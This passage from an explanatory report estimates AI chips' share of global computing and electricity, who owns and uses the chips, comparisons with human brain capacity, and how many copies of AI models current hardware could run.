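There is no current inventory of PCs, phones and consoles to compare these totals with. Epoch AI argues that consumer devices do not matter much for AI, partly because Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in about $200 billion of the roughly $800 billion that the world spent on semiconductors in 2025. But Nvidia's share of spending can differ a lot from its share of computing operations, since about three-quarters of its revenue is gross profit.

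AI Impacts put the total 32-bit capacity of GPUs and TPUs in early 2023 at 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. AI chips contributed very little at that precision, so the total can stand for non-AI hardware, meaning gaming cards and the graphics processors in PCs, phones and consoles. A rough calculation can assume that the capacity of this hardware kept growing until the end of 2025 at the rates the same estimate implies for the years since 2007, which were 14%, 22% and 28% a year for the low, middle and high totals.

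A comparison at 16 bits also requires an assumption about how much faster chips run at 16 bits than at 32. Some older graphics chips are no faster, many newer ones are twice as fast, and recent gaming cards and phones have special circuits for AI that are faster still. The table uses factors of one, two and four.

| Case | Other graphics hardware, 32-bit (FLOP/s) | AI chips' share at 32 bits | Other graphics hardware, 16-bit (FLOP/s) | AI chips' share at 16 bits |
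|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 40% | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| Middle | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 16% | 1.4 × 10²² | 59% |
| High | 1.5 × 10²² | 8% | 6.1 × 10²² | 24% |

At 16 bits, AI chips had between a quarter and nine-tenths of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, perhaps a little over half. At 32 bits they had less than half even in the case most favourable to them, partly because game consoles have so much capacity at that precision. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s, each rated at 10.3 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, so these consoles alone can do about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, well over half as much as all the AI chips.

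The calculation leaves out ordinary processors, and including them would lower AI's share somewhat. It also counts all AI accelerators as AI computing, although some are used in scientific supercomputers. It counts no other chips as AI computing, although phones and PCs run small models.

The growth in AI's share is clearer than its level. By March 2023, the suppliers in Epoch AI's data had sold about 0.4 million H100e, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Under the middle assumptions, that was about 5% of the world's capacity. Including chips from before 2022 would raise the figure a little, but AI's share must still have grown several-fold in under three years.

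### AI's share of data-centre electricity

The Decoder reports that the chips in the January 2026 release need more than 10 gigawatts by themselves. Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, because of cooling, networking and the rest of each server. A continuous draw of 20 gigawatts would use 175 terawatt-hours in a year.

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. AI's share of this was therefore at most about two-fifths when Epoch AI released the data. The actual share was lower because owners had not yet installed all the chips, chips do not always draw full power, and data centres used more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

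### How much the leading developers use

The companies best known for AI do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Capacity (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
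| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The figure for OpenAI has the best support, because the company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converted that into chips using the power each Nvidia model needs and the mix of models Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because its main source is a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main uncertainty is how Google and Meta divide their chips internally.

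OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for about 3.5 million H100e. That is 22% of the chips in operation if the installation lag was one quarter and 30% if it was two, consistent with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of 20–30%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as five percentage points to the share. Including Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs raises the share to 38–51%.

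Epoch AI has no full breakdown of what the other chips do. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Google and Meta also use many chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Other likely uses are smaller developers' language models, models that anyone can download and run, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics.

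The leading developers' share is probably rising. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e, or 8% of the 5 million sold by that September. A year later its share, measured with the same one-quarter lag, was 11%. Spending on compute has continued to grow, by 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The leading developers' share cannot rise at this rate for long. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

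### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a customer in a third. American cloud companies build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing outside China. A country's share therefore depends on whether a source counts chips by location, owner or user.

Epoch AI uses customs records to track where AI chips go. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so its exports and other countries' imports show where the chips go first. By this measure, Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips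 by number, so its average chip is roughly half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference in speed to export controls and China's reliance on slower chip models.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI calculates. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to a company regardless of location, so these figures do not give countries' shares of data centres.

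China's share of the world's AI computing capacity is 10% by location, about twice its 5% share by ownership. Smuggling explains some of the gap, since the ownership estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern that fits smuggling. Even if the $3 billion difference had all been spent on B200s at $37,000 each, it would have bought only about 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the world's stock. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as differences in method and in the dates covered.

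Nobody has published a comparable breakdown by the country of the user. The five developers in the table are all American, so by Epoch AI's middle estimates, American companies used at least 38–51% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Many of the people who send requests to their models live in other countries.

Epoch AI also keeps records of individual GPU clusters, but these cover only 10–20% of the world total, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. Country shares from those records depend heavily on which clusters are publicly known. Tech Jack Solutions mistakenly applies the same coverage limit to the growth figure of 3.3× a year, which comes from chip sales and covers most of the market.

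The TOP500 list is an even worse guide to where AI chips are, because it includes few commercial AI clusters and a single submission can change a country's share. LineShine, which was not on the list a year earlier, alone accounted for 11% of the combined speed on the November 2026 list.

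## Converting the total into human brains and copies of an AI system

Numbers like 10²² FLOP/s are hard to picture, so researchers sometimes convert them into human brains. Hilbert and López did this for the general-purpose computers of 2007. They assumed that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 connections that carry up to 1,000 nerve impulses per second, for a total of 10¹⁷ impulses per second. The computers' 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second therefore equal 64 brains. Hilbert's website gives this figure, but the *Science* paper puts the computers in the same range as one brain. By the 10¹⁷ measure, the world's computers equalled one brain in 1999.

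The comparison arbitrarily treats one instruction as equal to one nerve impulse, and it assumes that neurons fire at their maximum rate of 1,000 impulses a second. On average, they fire about once a second or less. At one impulse a second, the computers of 2007 would equal 64,000 brains.

AI Impacts (2016) made a similar comparison using its estimate of the world's computing capacity in 2015, 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimates it knew of for the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, the world's hardware could run 200 to 1,500 minds as efficient as human ones. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives anywhere from one fifty-thousandth of a mind to about 50 million minds.

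### Why estimates of the brain differ

Most of this spread comes from a difference in goals. Some researchers estimate the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology, and others the amount needed to do what a brain can do. Simulating the biology can take far more, just as simulating the current through every transistor in a pocket calculator would take vastly more operations than the calculator's own sums.

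AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain and to match its functions. In a 2008 study of how to copy a brain into software, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of firing neurons, 10²² for a model that includes each cell's electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes the cell's chemistry. Eric Drexler compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks, and concluded that less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match the brain's basic functions.

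Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked at how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ impulses cross the connections between neurons each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
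- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job existing software can roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method uses the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts can pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every floating-point operation erases at least one bit, that is also the upper limit in FLOP/s.
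- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly. AI Impacts' version gives 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, if brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He called the evidence inconclusive and noted that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

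Carlsmith also warned that having enough hardware does not mean having the right software. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was already faster than the top of his central range, but nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does. Machine learning also requires computation for training. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train.

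His figures also assume that memory never slows the computer down, though it often does. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### All human brains together

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches the raw speed of one human brain by Carlsmith's middle figure. The newest complete count of AI chips, about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, then corresponds to about 20 million brains. By the same figure, the brains of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would total about 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

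The number of years needed to catch up, counted from the end of 2025, is ln(all brains ÷ stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor). The table uses both the average growth in AI chip capacity since 2022, 3.3× a year, and the slower recent rate of 2.5×.

| FLOP/s per brain | Brains equal to 2 × 10²² FLOP/s | All human brains (FLOP/s) | Years to match at 3.3× | Years to match at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
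| 10¹³ | 2 billion | 8.2 × 10²² | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 8.2 × 10²⁷ | 10.8 | 14.1 |

About a year of each wait for the computing stock to match all human brains has already passed. If the stock has reached roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, as recent growth suggests, it matches the computing capacity of 60% of human brains at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, or 0.6% at 10¹⁵.

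While growth lasts, changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 moves the date when computing capacity matches humanity by only four years at 3.3× annual growth, or five at 2.5×. It is less certain that growth can last that long. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. To grow the stock by 2.5× a year, companies would therefore have to multiply their spending by about 1.9 each year. By 2031 they would be spending about $25 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of today's gross world product, and the stock would still be more than a year away from matching humanity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

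Epoch AI concludes that growth of this kind is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. If spending instead stayed at $1 trillion a year and prices kept falling at the usual rate, the stock would match the combined computing power of all human brains around 2041, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. Assuming 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, it would do so in 2027 in either case.

Physical supply could slow growth sooner. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan. Designers have also gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which used up most of the easy gains from lower precision.

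Electricity is another constraint. At early 2026 efficiency, 8.2 billion H100e would draw about 11,000 gigawatts, three times the world's average electricity use. If chips became 40% more efficient every year until mid-2032, the same capacity would still need about a third of the electricity the world uses today.

### How to count copies of an AI system

Because matching a brain's speed doesn't provide software that thinks, other researchers start from existing AI models and ask how many copies the world's chips could run. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every active parameter. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has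 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The number of copies is

copies = (capacity × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second),

where utilisation is the fraction of rated speed that the chips deliver in practice.

A model with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s per copy. At 10% utilisation, the 2 × 10²² FLOP/s of AI chips at the end of 2025 deliver 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, enough for 200 million copies. A copy here is one stream of text, such as one conversation or one agent working on a task. A group of chips can serve hundreds of streams from one set of parameters, so the data centres do not store the model 200 million times.

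Utilisation is the weakest part of this calculation, because it depends on how much text each copy must keep track of. To write one token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. One read serves all the streams in a group, so each stream's share is small. But the chips must also read each stream's own cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far, again for every new token. For Kimi K2.6 the cache takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and 16 times as much at 128,000.

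Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models these limits for Kimi K2.6 running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and allowed for waiting times and for chips that fall short of their rated speeds. The last column is the output divided by 50 tokens a second.

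| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Total output (tokens per second) | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

For the same chips and model, the simple formula with 10% utilisation gives 250 million copies. That is reasonable for ordinary chat but too high for agents with very long contexts, such as those that work through a large body of code. Epoch AI's figure for these agents is 10 million, which is 25 times lower, but it is probably too low because Epoch AI treats every request as new. An agent that takes many steps on one task can keep its cache between steps instead of processing the same text again.

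Long reasoning slows the rate at which copies produce answers, but doesn't change the number of copies. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, 200 million copies produce answers about as fast as 18 million copies that don't reason.

These totals also assume that the chips do nothing else. But developers also need chips for research and training, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about half of its computing capacity in 2025 to run models for users. Other companies use their chips to choose advertisements or generate video.

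The number of copies actually running is therefore much smaller. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research company Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If their models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 560 million a second, the output of 11 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

### Published estimates

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalents, manufacturers could make. It finds that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The range is wide because models differ so much in cost. These figures agree with the calculations above, given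 that the stock is still growing.

For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how many copies of an AI model one leading company would use to automate its own research. Dean assumed that the company would have 15–20% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027 and use 6% of its share to run them. In the first quarter of 2027 it would run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each at 230 tokens a second. By the fourth quarter it would run 600,000 copies of a model with 2 trillion parameters, each at 430 tokens a second. The forecast's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about a million copies at 500 words a second.

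The company in Dean's forecast could run fewer copies of a model at a higher speed, so a number of copies means little without a speed. On 1,000 of the specialised chips that Dean expects for 2027, the larger model could run as 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, with their caches filling the memory. If the model were spread over groups of ten chips, with each group running only ten copies, it could run as 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

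Dean based these figures on memory speed, but the chips may not be able to do arithmetic fast enough to support the first one. The 300,000 copies would need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The chips Dean allots to them, 400,000 H100e, would reach about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s even at 4-bit precision, so they would have to run at nearly 90% of their rated speed. When Epoch AI fitted its own model to the benchmark runs, the best fit had chips reaching only about 65% of their rated speed even when arithmetic was the only limit. The fourth-quarter figure needs only about a quarter of the rated speed because the AI model is smaller. Dean's hardware forecast has been slightly low so far, with 18 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 compared with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million.

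In the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, started instead from the computing power used for training. He argued that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The logic is sound, since training a model takes far more computing than using it once, but the number of copies depends on how much computing the training takes.

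By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, three times as many as running the model. The computing used to train on *D* tokens could therefore produce 3*D* tokens, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is enough for about 190,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second for a year. The rule leaves out training by trial and error, which now also uses a lot of computing. Karnofsky's figure is over a thousand times higher than 190,000 because he relied on a forecast in which human-level AI needs a far larger training run. Even without such a large training run, developers could run many copies, because they own or rent much more hardware than one training run occupies. With the example model above, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have run about 17 million copies.

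Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts OpenAI's "AI workforce" at 10 million in 2026 and expects a billion within three years, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类*. The 10 million is close to the 17 million just calculated. The billion rests on the assumption that the leading developers' effective AI population grows tenfold a year. OpenAI's chip capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, so the rest of the growth would have to come from models that do the same work with less computing.

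### Is a copy a worker?

The formula counts only text, so 200 million copies are not necessarily equivalent to 200 million workers. One way to test the comparison is to estimate how many tokens a day's work takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed about 140 million tokens for the equivalent of an eight-hour day, later revised to about 10 million.

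Ten million tokens in eight hours is 347 a second, so if an agent has to write them all, replacing one worker takes seven copies that each write 50 tokens a second. If the 10 million include what the agent reads, and it reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, it has to write only 13 a second, and one copy does the work of almost four people. With the original 140 million, replacing one worker would take 4 copies if the total includes reading and 97 if it doesn't. Estimates of the AI workforce can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred for the same hardware.

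The comparison with an eight-hour day leaves out that copies can work around the clock, which gives them more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. Epoch AI also expects small, cheap models to keep catching up quickly with today's best models, which would let the same chips run more copies at any given level of ability.

Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task the model cannot do, because the copies have much the same knowledge and make many of the same mistakes. Extra copies can also run out of useful work. Dean expects the leading company to keep research automation at 6% of its computing capacity in late 2027 and give 35% to experiments, because by then it would have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.
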